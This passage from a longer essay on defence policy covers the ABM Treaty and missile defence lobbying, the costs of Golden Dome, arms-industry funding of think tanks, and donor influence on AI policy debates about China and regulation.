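Officials who agree on how far China is behind can still describe the gap in ways that suit their aims. Suppose China is six months behind, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. An official who wants more money can truthfully say that China will reach today's American level in half a year. One who wants to slow down can truthfully say that American models handle tasks twice as long as Chinese models can. Labs that cite China when they oppose regulation have a reason to prefer the first description.

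### What an independent estimate of an AI rival would need

Satellites ended the missile gap because anyone with the photographs could count launchers. For AI, outsiders can test models that Chinese companies release, and satellites can show large data centres and their power supply. Records of chip sales also help, although they omit smuggled chips. None of this reveals an unreleased model or an improvement in training methods. An honest estimate would therefore give a range and state the most likely value separately from the worst case. Hart similarly argued in 1978 that worst-case analysis had real value but should not be the main content of a national estimate.

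The Senate committee recommended panels with a broad range of views, estimates that show their assumptions and disagreements, and net assessments that compare both sides. All three would be harder for AI, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the labs or own shares in them. An independent panel could take evidence from the labs, but its members would need to have no financial interest in its findings, and some should doubt that there is a race. It would also need staff able to test Chinese models themselves. For a net assessment, American labs would have to show the panel their unreleased models, since otherwise it would compare only what each country has published.

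The committee also wrote that "Policymakers must define the questions, not the answers." Jay Clayton is currently responsible for both, because he heads the Super Intelligence Force and oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress. Even if he is scrupulous, an analyst who concluded that China was far behind would weaken the case for the Force's effort to keep the United States ahead.

Someone would also have to check the forecasts afterwards. Abbot Smith writes in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that he tried to calculate a "batting average" for the estimates and found it impossible. A forecast can be checked if it says that a Chinese company will release a model with a stated score by a stated date, but not if it says only that China "may" seek superiority. Checking a series of specific forecasts would show whether the errors are always in the same direction.

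Garthoff also criticised Cold War analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed. They rarely asked how far the Soviet Union was reacting to American weapons, some of which the United States had bought because of earlier estimates. China may similarly be shaping its AI programme in response to American chip controls and military contracts. Analysts who ignored this could mistake a Chinese reaction for proof of the original threat and recommend more of the policy that had caused it.

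Finally, the public would have to be able to see and check the estimate. Hart proposed that the CIA's director regularly release whatever he safely could about Soviet strength, because the public was otherwise learning about it from selective leaks. If only the Force and the companies saw an estimate of Chinese AI, anyone who wanted to frighten or reassure Congress could leak the paragraph that suited them, as somebody did in 1976.

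## Missile defence and the end of the ABM Treaty

Some former members of Team B, including Daniel Graham and Paul Wolfowitz, later promoted defences against long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned almost all such defences. It was in force for nearly thirty years, and for about twenty of them the US government funded research into the kind of shield the treaty banned.

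### What the treaty forbade

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory, but could protect its capital and one field of missile silos with at most 100 interceptors at each. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional or national shield, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of* explains. A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*.

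The treaty was looser on research. In the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, Article IV exempts systems used for development and testing at agreed ranges, with up to fifteen launchers. Article V bans each side from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Scientists could study a space laser in a laboratory but not test one in orbit. Either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

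Limiting missile defence can help prevent a war because a modest defence helps a country that strikes first far more than one that waits. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the other side's. The victim could fire back with 200, but if the attacker had a defence that could stop 150, only 50 would arrive. The same defence would do little for the victim, because 850 of the attacker's 1,000 warheads would get through. In a crisis, each side would therefore have more reason to fear a first strike. A rival would also build more warheads to overwhelm the defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the treaty wrote this link between offence and defence into law.

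At first, missile defence had little political support. The United States built its one permitted site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but in October 1975, a day after the site became fully operational, the House voted to close it. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

### Reagan's speech

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan ended a televised speech on the defence budget by asking scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The previous September, Edward Teller had told him about a proposed laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Daniel Graham had founded High Frontier, a group supported by the Heritage Foundation and some of Reagan's wealthy friends. It wanted to use existing technology to put several hundred satellites armed with interceptors into orbit. Pentagon reviewers thought the plan unworkable, and Teller and Graham disagreed about what to build. In February 1983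 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, frustrated by fights in Congress over new offensive missiles, told Reagan that they favoured more work on defence. A few White House aides then drafted Reagan's appeal to scientists and told the secretaries of state and defence only shortly before the broadcast.

Arms companies had a small part in Reagan's missile defence speech. Maxwell Hunter, a Lockheed engineer, had promoted space lasers to Senator Malcolm Wallop in 1979, but no company had a shield ready to sell. Reagan had disliked relying on nuclear retaliation for years, and he thought it better to save lives than to avenge them. Frances FitzGerald's history of the programme gives more weight to politics. According to Carnegie Moscow Center's *Way Out There in the Blue*, a summary of a talk she gave in 2000, she argues that Americans' debate about defence policy is not about reality or the best intelligence.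 The speech came when a popular movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, and it gave Reagan a hopeful answer. His sincere belief and his political need can both explain the speech without any pressure from contractors.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", spent roughly $30 billion in its first decade. It gave work to companies and laboratories across the country, and so gave the companies a stake in the programme. The researchers also became the main source of information about whether their work was succeeding. Teller wrote to the White House in 1983 that the nuclear-powered laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons work at Teller's own laboratory, thought this badly overstated, but the laboratory's director did not let him send a correction. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would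 need at least another decade of research to know whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work.

### The "broad" reading of 1985

Research on space weapons would eventually need tests in space, which Article V of the ABM Treaty banned. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical principles. The argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's lawyer, who took Article V to cover only interceptors, launchers and radars because the treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" them. On this reading, lasers fell under Agreed Statement D, reprinted that month in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. The statement dealt with systems based on "other physical principles" and required only that the two countries discuss limits on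 them. Sofaer reasoned that it would have been unnecessary if Article V had already banned such systems.

Supporters of the traditional reading replied that "currently" made the list an example of what an ABM system was, so the treaty covered anything that did the same job. On this reading, Statement D still had a purpose, because it governed lasers at fixed sites on land, the only place where the treaty let anyone develop them. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the new reading, and allied governments protested. Within days Reagan decided that the broad reading was legally justified but that SDI would keep to the narrow one. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn studied the ratification record and concluded that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate. Congress then refused to fund tests that would have been legal only under the broad reading.

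The pressure in 1985 came from officials, especially Pentagon hawks such as Richard Perle. The limit survived because the Senate, US allies and Secretary of State George Shultz defended it.

### Reykjavik and the shrinking of the programme

In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, and they came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for that time. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without agreement. No SDI weapon was nearly ready, so the limit would probably have done the programme little technical harm, but its supporters feared it would lead Congress to stop funding the work.

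SDI certainly concerned Soviet leaders. They tried to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty and limit space-based defences while negotiating START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The advocates' best historical claim is that SDI frightened the Soviet Union into bargaining. But in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on medium-range missiles depend on limits to SDI, and he and Reagan signed one that December. Soviet scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys would cost far less than the shield.

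When the Cold War ended, George H. W. Bush cut the plan down to a defence against limited attacks. The Congressional Budget Office (1992) examined a cheaper alternative that would have put a defence at Grand Forks by 1997 and delayed the full system until after 2005. During the 1991 Gulf War, television footage of Patriot interceptors apparently destroying Iraqi missiles had made missile defence look practical. Government auditors later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements.

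The Clinton administration moved most of the money to defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty allowed, but research continued at $3 billion to $4 billion a year, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, a left-leaning project on US foreign policy. The Soviet Union had collapsed and the programme had lost most of its political support, but its budget was still large enough to sustain its contractors and experts.

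### From the Contract with America to the Act of 1999

The revival began in think tanks. The Carnegie Endowment (1997) found that the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Security Policy, run by a former Reagan official, persuaded Republican leaders to put missile defence into their 1994 election platform, the Contract with America. Heritage also assembled a study team under former SDI officials. These officials are the clearest link between the research that the treaty permitted and the campaign to end the treaty, since they were now arguing for deployment with expertise the government had paid for.

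A determined lobby with industry money and friendly legislators failed at first to get missile defences deployed. In 1996 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Republican bill requiring deployment could cost up to $60 billion, and the bill split the party. Spring (1996) called the estimate flawed in a Heritage paper, *The CBO Estimate On Missile Defense*, but Republican leaders withdrew the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) concluded that the issue had failed in two elections because voters did not feel threatened by enemy missiles.

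In 1995 the US intelligence agencies judged that no new country would be able to hit the continental United States with a missile in the next fifteen years. Republicans in Congress objected and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In July 1998 it concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to do so, possibly with little warning. Its nine members included Wolfowitz but also the physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing sceptic of missile defence, so it was better balanced than Team B. Unlike the agencies, though, it assessed what a country could do rather than what it was likely to do. Its forecast was also hard to check, because outsiders rarely know when a government makes such a decision. Garwin later objected when politicians used the report to argue for deploying missile defences.

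On 31 August 1998, six weeks after the report, North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. Its third stage, which American analysts had not expected, failed to put a satellite into orbit. The launch gave advocates of missile defence the visible threat they had lacked. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, which made it policy to deploy a limited national defence "as soon as is technologically possible". Contracts in particular states can't explain a majority of that size. Many Democrats voted for the Act to remove the issue from the next election, and the Nautilus Institute's *Seventh ISODARCO-Beijing Seminar on Arms Control* judges that Clinton's strategy neutralised it.

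North Korea first flew a missile with intercontinental range in 2017, so the 1995 estimate that Congress had distrusted was correct. But the alarm of 1998 was partly reasonable, because North Korea suspended its long-range tests between 1999 and 2006 while it negotiated, and might otherwise have moved faster.

### Clinton's deferral and Bush's withdrawal

Clinton said he would decide on deployment based on cost, technical readiness, the threat and the effect on arms control. The Pentagon had been quoting $12.7 billion, the amount budgeted for 1999 to 2005. Boese (2000), in *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions*, reported that estimates covering a longer period or a larger system were nearly three to five times as high.

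The tests had mixed results. An interceptor hit a dummy warhead over the Pacific in October 1999, another missed in January 2000 when its cooling system failed, and a third never separated from its booster rocket in July 2000. The tests were also much simpler than a real attack. Crews knew when the target would fly and what path it would take, and a beacon on the target helped them to track it. The target carried one balloon as a decoy, much brighter than the warhead, whereas an enemy could release many balloons that looked like warheads. The Pentagon replied, reasonably, that early tests should be simple. But these tests could show only that one object could hit another at very high speed, not that the system could tell a warhead from realistic decoys, which critics thought was impossible. In September 2000, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

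George W. Bush set no such criteria, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, and he had promised in his campaign to build a missile defence. He made Rumsfeld defence secretary and Wolfowitz deputy secretary. In early September 2001 Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to restrict tests that would break the treaty. Senator Carl Levin, the chairman, dropped the restriction after the terrorist attacks of 11 September, which no missile defence could have stopped. Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December, and it took effect six months later. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not ask it to approve the withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House sued to challenge the withdrawal, and a judge dismissed the case.

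William Hartung and Michelle Ciarrocca, researchers at the World Policy Institute, made the strongest case that contractors were behind the policy. Hartung said in 2000 that Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon and TRW hoped missile defence would rescue them from falling share prices, and that they had given $2 million to 25 of its firmest supporters in Congress, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Interviews on “Missile Defense”*. These donations, an average of $80,000 each, don't show that anyone changed sides. The World Policy Institute's *Report Documents Domestic “Axis of Influence” Pushing Missile Defense* (2002) blames a network of contractors, conservative think tanks and military hardliners. The record fits this broader account better than one about contractors alone. The companies kept the programme alive and gave money to its supporters, but the president and officials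 who decided to leave the treaty had wanted to for years, and would probably have wanted to without the contractors.

Advocates could also answer the fear of an arms race by pointing to Russia's reaction. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not feel threatened, and in May 2002 it signed the Moscow Treaty, which further cut both countries' deployed warheads. If the withdrawal did provoke an arms race, it did so later. Vladimir Putin presented new weapons in 2018 as a response to the withdrawal. The War on the Rocks article *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, by the physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, accepts this explanation, but Putin may have wanted some of those weapons anyway.

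By the end of 2023, the interceptors that Bush deployed in Alaska and California had hit their targets in a little over half of their tests, nearly all under conditions set in advance. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* cites an estimate by Lamb and Grego that the United States has spent around $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over seven decades.

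### Golden Dome

A week after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China, and later named it Golden Dome. The Congressional Research Service explains that earlier policy was to stop missiles from states such as North Korea and to rely on nuclear deterrence against the larger powers. Trump put the price at $175 billion, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now puts it at $185 billion.

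The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system able to do what Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of this would go on satellites that attack missiles during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains that the satellites must fly low to reach a missile in time. Most are therefore over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, and engaging ten missiles launched together takes 7,800 satellites. At $22 million each, the first set would cost about $172 billion. Air resistance limits each satellite's life to five years, so the government would have to buy nearly 1,600 replacements a year, for about $34 billion.

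The shield would be a nearly ideal follow-on order for an arms maker. James Kurth watched production lines for signs that they were emptying, but this one would never empty, and each year's purchase would have the same strategic reason as the last. Yet the Congressional Budget Office says the shield would still not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

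Guetlein replies that outsiders base their estimates on multiplying the cost of old systems and overlook his cheaper design, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may be building something much smaller. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, is meant only to stop a small attack, either on the country's leaders or by a rogue state. But the Pentagon refused the budget office's requests for briefings, so nobody outside can test his figure.

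Twelve companies won prototype contracts for the space interceptors, worth up to $3.2 billion. They compete for prizes at four milestones, and in November 2026 the Pentagon dropped several that did poorly at the first. Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says that SpaceX was cut from the contest for software to control the satellites but remains in the hardware contest. Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin and the start-up True Anomaly among those still competing. Because the Pentagon can eliminate a company as prominent as SpaceX, the contest looks unlike the arrangements that Eisenhower feared.

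Other parts of the programme look more like them. The Space Force gave SpaceX $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft and $2.29 billion for a military data network, both without competition, and the Senate Appropriations Committee objected, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The two awards total 32 times the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with xAI, which SpaceX now owns. They pay for satellites rather than AI models, but they give the owner of one frontier lab a stake in military rivalry that OpenAI and Anthropic do not have. Missile defence also creates demand for AI, because people cannot choose targets for thousands of satellites within three minutes. Lamb and Grego warn that a boost-phase defence would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

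In November 2026 the same Republican-led committee proposed $9.4 billion for Golden Dome instead of the roughly $17 billion requested. Trump had sought almost all the money through a one-off party-line bill, and *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the committee's view that relying on such bills "threatens" the programme's success. The committee's proposal was smaller, but it put the money in the regular defence budget, where it would be easier to renew.

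New START, the last agreement that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, so Russia may now legally put more warheads on its existing missiles. China told reporters that Golden Dome "fuels an arms race". The retired general Frank McKenzie answered on CBS News that the system is inherently defensive, but the example of the 1,000 warheads shows why that wouldn't reassure a rival. China was already enlarging its arsenal before 2025, so Golden Dome can't have started that build-up, but it gives Russia and China a reason to refuse new limits.

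### Research under a limit

The ABM Treaty banned a nationwide missile defence but allowed much of the research towards one. Government money for that research supported laboratories, contractors and officials for years when no deployment was in prospect. Some of the people it supported later advised politicians that the treaty was out of date, and few others knew enough to contradict them. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if it stopped labs from releasing models above a certain level of ability but let them keep training such models privately. Officials reviewing whether the limit still made sense would naturally ask the researchers and their military customers for advice.

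This constituency was not strong enough on its own. It lost in 1985 and 1996, and won only after a North Korean launch and the election of a president who already agreed with it. But deploying even a few interceptors took years of visible construction, so in missile defence there was a wide gap between permitted research and a forbidden product. A lab that had trained a forbidden model could release it within days, so its supporters would need favourable political conditions only briefly.

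Banning the research as well would be hard to verify and would stop work on making AI safer. A more modest precaution would be to limit AI by what a model can do rather than by the computing power used to train it. In Agreed Statement D, the negotiators of 1972 expected new technology but left its limits for later discussion, and thirteen years later a government lawyer read that as permission to develop and test it. A limit on computing power would invite the same argument as soon as somebody found a more efficient training method. A limit on capabilities would be harder to evade, though also harder to measure.

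## Who pays for expert opinion: think tanks

Think tanks are institutes that study public policy and are funded mainly by gifts and grants. Two of them, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Security Policy, helped to put missile defence into the Republican platform of 1994. Think tank analysts testify before Congress, help to draft bills and comment in the news, usually as independent experts. Many of the best-known foreign policy think tanks take money from weapons companies.

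Think tank funding can change a debate without anybody lying. Imagine 100 defence analysts, half of whom favour a larger military budget. If donors pay the salaries of 40 from that half and 10 from the other, four in five working analysts will favour a larger budget, although nobody has changed their mind. Donors can also choose the questions. A grant to compare two missile designs pays for an honest study of which one to buy, but not of whether to buy either. Employed analysts may leave out an argument that could cost them the next grant. Funded views are also easier to find, because money pays for conferences, press officers and staff with time to answer reporters' calls.

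### What the arms companies give

The Quincy Institute, which also published the count of retired four-star officers, has the most complete figures. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) uses the donor lists and annual reports of 50 leading American think tanks to tally gifts from 2019 to 2023 from foreign governments, the US government, the 100 largest defence companies and nine other contractors. Most think tanks report gifts only in ranges, so the tally uses the lowest figure in each range.

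| | Arms companies | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 2019–2023 | $34.7 million | More than $110 million |
| Largest donors | Northrop Grumman $5.6 million, Lockheed Martin $2.6 million, Mitsubishi $2.1 million | United Arab Emirates $16.7 million, United Kingdom $15.5 million, Qatar $9.1 million |
| Largest recipients | Atlantic Council $10.2 million, Center for a New American Security (CNAS) $6.6 million, Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) $4.1 million | Atlantic Council $20.8 million, Brookings Institution $17.1 million, German Marshall Fund $16.1 million |

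The real totals are higher, since 18 of the 50 institutes name no donors. But the researchers defined arms companies broadly, including Mitsubishi, IBM, the consultancy McKinsey and the drug maker Merck, which earn most of their money from other business. Even with this broad definition, the arms companies' gifts come to about $7 million a year, while contractors spent $31 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2009. Think tanks are a cheap way to reach legislators. From 2021 to 2024, 79% of the think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from institutes that take contractors' money.

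Foreign governments sometimes pay for a particular study. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates gave CNAS $250,000 for a private report on whether to join an international arrangement that restricts exports of missiles and drones. The arrangement had kept the Emirates from buying American armed drones. Their ambassador wrote that the report would "help push the debate in the right direction". In 2020, four years after the payment, the United States announced plans to sell them armed drones, but nobody has shown that the report contributed.

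Quincy also has a position, and says that it aims to expose the dangers of "an overly militarized American foreign policy". According to Hartmann, in *A Conversation with the Quincy Institute’s Nick Cleveland-Stout*, some of its strongest support comes from the philanthropies of George Soros and Charles Koch, and it takes nothing from contractors or governments. Its donors can choose analysts who agree with them, just as Lockheed can. Anyone can check its figures against the published donor lists, but its interpretations need more care. Quincy extended the count to 75 institutes in March 2026, and its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggested that funding might explain why so many of them supported the American attack on Iran. But three of the pro-war institutes that it criticises publish no donors, so the tracker can't link their views to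 funding.

### Who gets quoted on Ukraine

An earlier study, the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023), counted mentions of 33 think tanks to gauge their visibility in *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* articles about American military support for Ukraine from March 2022 to January 2023. Of 1,247 mentions, 1,064 (85%) were of think tanks with money from the Pentagon or its contractors and 147 (12%) were of think tanks without it. The rest were of think tanks whose donors the researchers could not identify.

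The 85% is less striking than it looks. Of the 27 institutes whose funding the researchers could establish, 21 took money from defence contractors. If reporters had quoted all 27 equally often, the funded institutes would have had 78% of the mentions, but they had 88%. The researchers also counted an institute as funded however little it received. The Carnegie Endowment gets less than 1% of its income from defence contractors, and counting it as unfunded would reduce the 85% to 77%.

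The breakdown of mentions strengthens Quincy's case, though. Human Rights Watch accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions of unfunded institutes. In the sample of its comments that the researchers read, it discussed abuses in the war and took no position on American arms. The other five unfunded institutes had 29 mentions between them in eleven months, so readers of these newspapers heard very little from think tanks without defence money about whether to send weapons.

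The researchers also read ten publications or press comments from each leading institute and found that the heavily funded institutes argued more often for sending weapons and raising military spending. The sample is small, and readers who know who paid for a text may judge its tone differently. Russia had also invaded Ukraine, which was reason enough for many analysts to want to arm Ukraine. Quincy says that it found a correlation but did not establish a cause. Companies may prefer to give to institutes that reporters already quote.

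### What nuclear analysts say about donors

In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas summarise a study for which they interviewed think-tank analysts and the grant managers who fund them about how money affects analysts. They also examined 45 of the world's top-ranked institutes on foreign affairs and security, all of which acknowledged money from nuclear weapons contractors, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both.

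Outright censorship was rare, but one analyst described a whole project being cancelled after a major funder intervened. Most of the analysts admitted censoring themselves, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off donors. A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapons was "not that interested" in the research. The manager said the company gave money to improve its brand, and in the hope that recipients would think twice before saying anything harmful to it. Another manager, quoted in *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) in Quincy's own magazine, Responsible Statecraft, said that recipients know they may lose their funding if they are "very disloyal".

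Egeland and Pelopidas think the largest effect comes earlier, when donors decide which institutes and questions to support. In the Quincy Institute's panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas said that analysts may well believe what they write, but that a think tank that knows what its donors expect will hire people who already agree with them. He pointed out that the United States and Russia dismantled about 80% of their nuclear arsenals between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, yet the institutes he studied mostly recommend small adjustments. That may be because funding and hiring filter out other views, or because analysts who want governments to listen propose only what governments would consider.

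The study's anonymous interviews can establish that self-censorship happens, but not how much it changes published advice. Most institutes don't reveal the size of their gifts, so a small grant from an allied government counts the same as a large one from a missile maker. Because all 45 institutes took such money, the study had no group without it for comparison. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge that some institutes depend only slightly on this money, and say they value the work of many institutes. Their own programme refuses money from both the nuclear industry and anti-nuclear campaigners, and the European Research Council paid for the study.

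### The think tanks' defence

Think tanks reply that they disclose their donors and that their scholars reach their own conclusions. CSIS recommended a reserve of munitions that would be very profitable for arms makers, in a report that quoted Lockheed Martin's chief executive. CSIS told Quincy that it lists its donors on its website and names the funder of any report that has dedicated funding. This report was paid for out of general funds, so it didn't name donors, and neither did any of the newspaper articles that Quincy examined. Many think tanks disclose less than CSIS does. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), co-written by a researcher on the Quincy study, reports a survey in which 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa.

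There is some evidence of editorial independence. The Emirati ambassador and other donors once commented on an Atlantic Council draft about Iran, and its author accepted some small changes but kept her main argument. At Quincy's panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez, of the research group On Think Tanks, said that how donors give matters more than who they are, because an institute with unrestricted funds can set its own agenda while one funded project by project cannot. General funding of the kind CSIS receives may therefore protect analysts better than the dedicated funding it discloses.

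Institutes could also say that donors fund analysts who already agree with them and don't change what those analysts think. This is probably often true, and when it is, the analysts aren't selling their opinions. But it doesn't answer Pelopidas's argument, because a donor who funds only people who already agree still changes which views reach Congress.

Separating the two would require a change in funding that had nothing to do with the institute's views. The Heritage Foundation stopped taking money from the defence industry around 2023, and its president has since promised to confront contractors. But Heritage may have refused the money because its views had already changed. A better case would be a company that ended all its gifts after a merger or a bad year. A researcher could then proceed as follows:

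1. Collect articles by analysts at the institutes that lost the money and at similar institutes that didn't, for several years before and after.
2. Remove the names and ask independent readers whether each article supports higher military spending.
3. Compare the changes. If support fell from 60% to 45% of articles at the institutes that lost the money and from 60% to 55% at the others, the loss would account for about 10 of the 15 points.
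4. Follow individual analysts. If the same people changed what they wrote, the money had influenced them. If the institute's position changed only because it hired different people, the donor had worked through selection.

If neither changed, the donor was probably paying for opinions the institute would have published anyway. Nobody could do this well today, because too many institutes hide their donors or report gifts in wide ranges.

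### Money in AI policy

There is no comparable count for AI. Quincy based its list of companies mainly on defence revenue in 2023, before OpenAI and Anthropic had large Pentagon agreements. It also left out private foundations, which are among the main funders of research on AI risk.

The largest of these foundations is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organisation that works mostly for the government, and that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, made companies report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. RAND refuses money from arms makers,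 but here it accepted a donor with strong views on a policy it was advising on. The case resembles the ones that Quincy criticises, except that the donor wanted tighter rules.

Donors also pay for staff inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico's reporting in 2023 prompted criticism that the fellows would steer attention towards speculative disasters and rules that only the largest labs could afford to follow. The offices choose their fellows and set their tasks, which limits what a donor can demand, but the donor still helps decide who is available. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also helped pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* describes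 a nonprofit that gives Google, Meta, Palantir and other companies direct access to the congressional staff who regulate them.

After the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed in 2021, Eric Schmidt founded and financed his own think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which continues the commission's argument about competition with China. The objection to his investments in AI companies also applies to the think tank.

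Critics attack the cautious side in much the same terms. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), an investigation for the conservative *Washington Examiner*, objects that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a United Nations panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties justify disclosure, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong, just as Lockheed's gifts don't show that Ukraine didn't need tanks.

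### Donors who disagree

Arms companies compete for contracts, but all gain when the defence budget grows, so they mostly give to institutes that favour higher spending. Egeland and Pelopidas found that money from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons was "minuscule by comparison".

AI donors are much more evenly matched. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit that favours stricter regulation, only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That is almost three times what contractors gave the 75 think tanks in Quincy's count for 2024. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't name their donors, a total that probably includes Anthropic's gift.

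Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, argues for light regulation and does not have to name its donors. Its director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say" (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. OpenAI says that its president, Greg Brockman, donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026).

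Build American AI has also paid for opinion more crudely than think-tank donors usually do. *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, an article in the critical newsletter Obsolete, cites a *WIRED* report that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. An influencer who accepts such an offer may have had no opinion about China before, whereas a hawkish analyst supported by an arms company probably believes the argument.

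Donors who disagree about regulating AI sometimes agree about China. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose researchers later argued for restricting China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment. Amodei, whose company pays for the campaign for stricter rules, also wants chip controls that would keep the United States ahead. But some donors who fear advanced AI reject the race altogether. They support groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

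## Selling abroad: NATO enlargement, arms exports and AI exports

Companies that sell abroad can gain or lose business depending on which side foreign governments take. A country that joins an American alliance is likely to buy American weapons, while one that stays close to a rival is not. Arms makers may therefore gain when countries choose sides, but a company that hopes to sell to the rival would lose.

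The best-known claim that this interest shaped American policy is about the enlargement of NATO, the American-led alliance whose members promise to defend one another. In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former Soviet allies.

### The committee to expand NATO

Bruce Jackson was president of the US Committee to Expand NATO, a lobbying group formed in 1996, and also director of strategic planning at Lockheed Martin, then the world's largest arms maker. *Expanding Nato Means Boon For Arms Makers*, a 1997 *New York Times* story published in The Spokesman-Review, describes the intimate dinners he gave at night for senators and foreign officials. Jackson said he kept the two roles separate. An executive of the industry's trade association put the new members' market for fighter jets alone at $10 billion and said that whoever got in first would "have a lock for the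 next quarter-century".

Bernard Schwartz, whose company Loral had merged into Lockheed, attended one of the dinners with senators. A few weeks later he gave $50,000 to the Democrats' Senate campaign committee, according to Multinational Monitor's *Pentagon Welfare*. Lockheed and the owner of Bell Helicopter also helped fund ethnic lobbying groups that wanted NATO enlargement.

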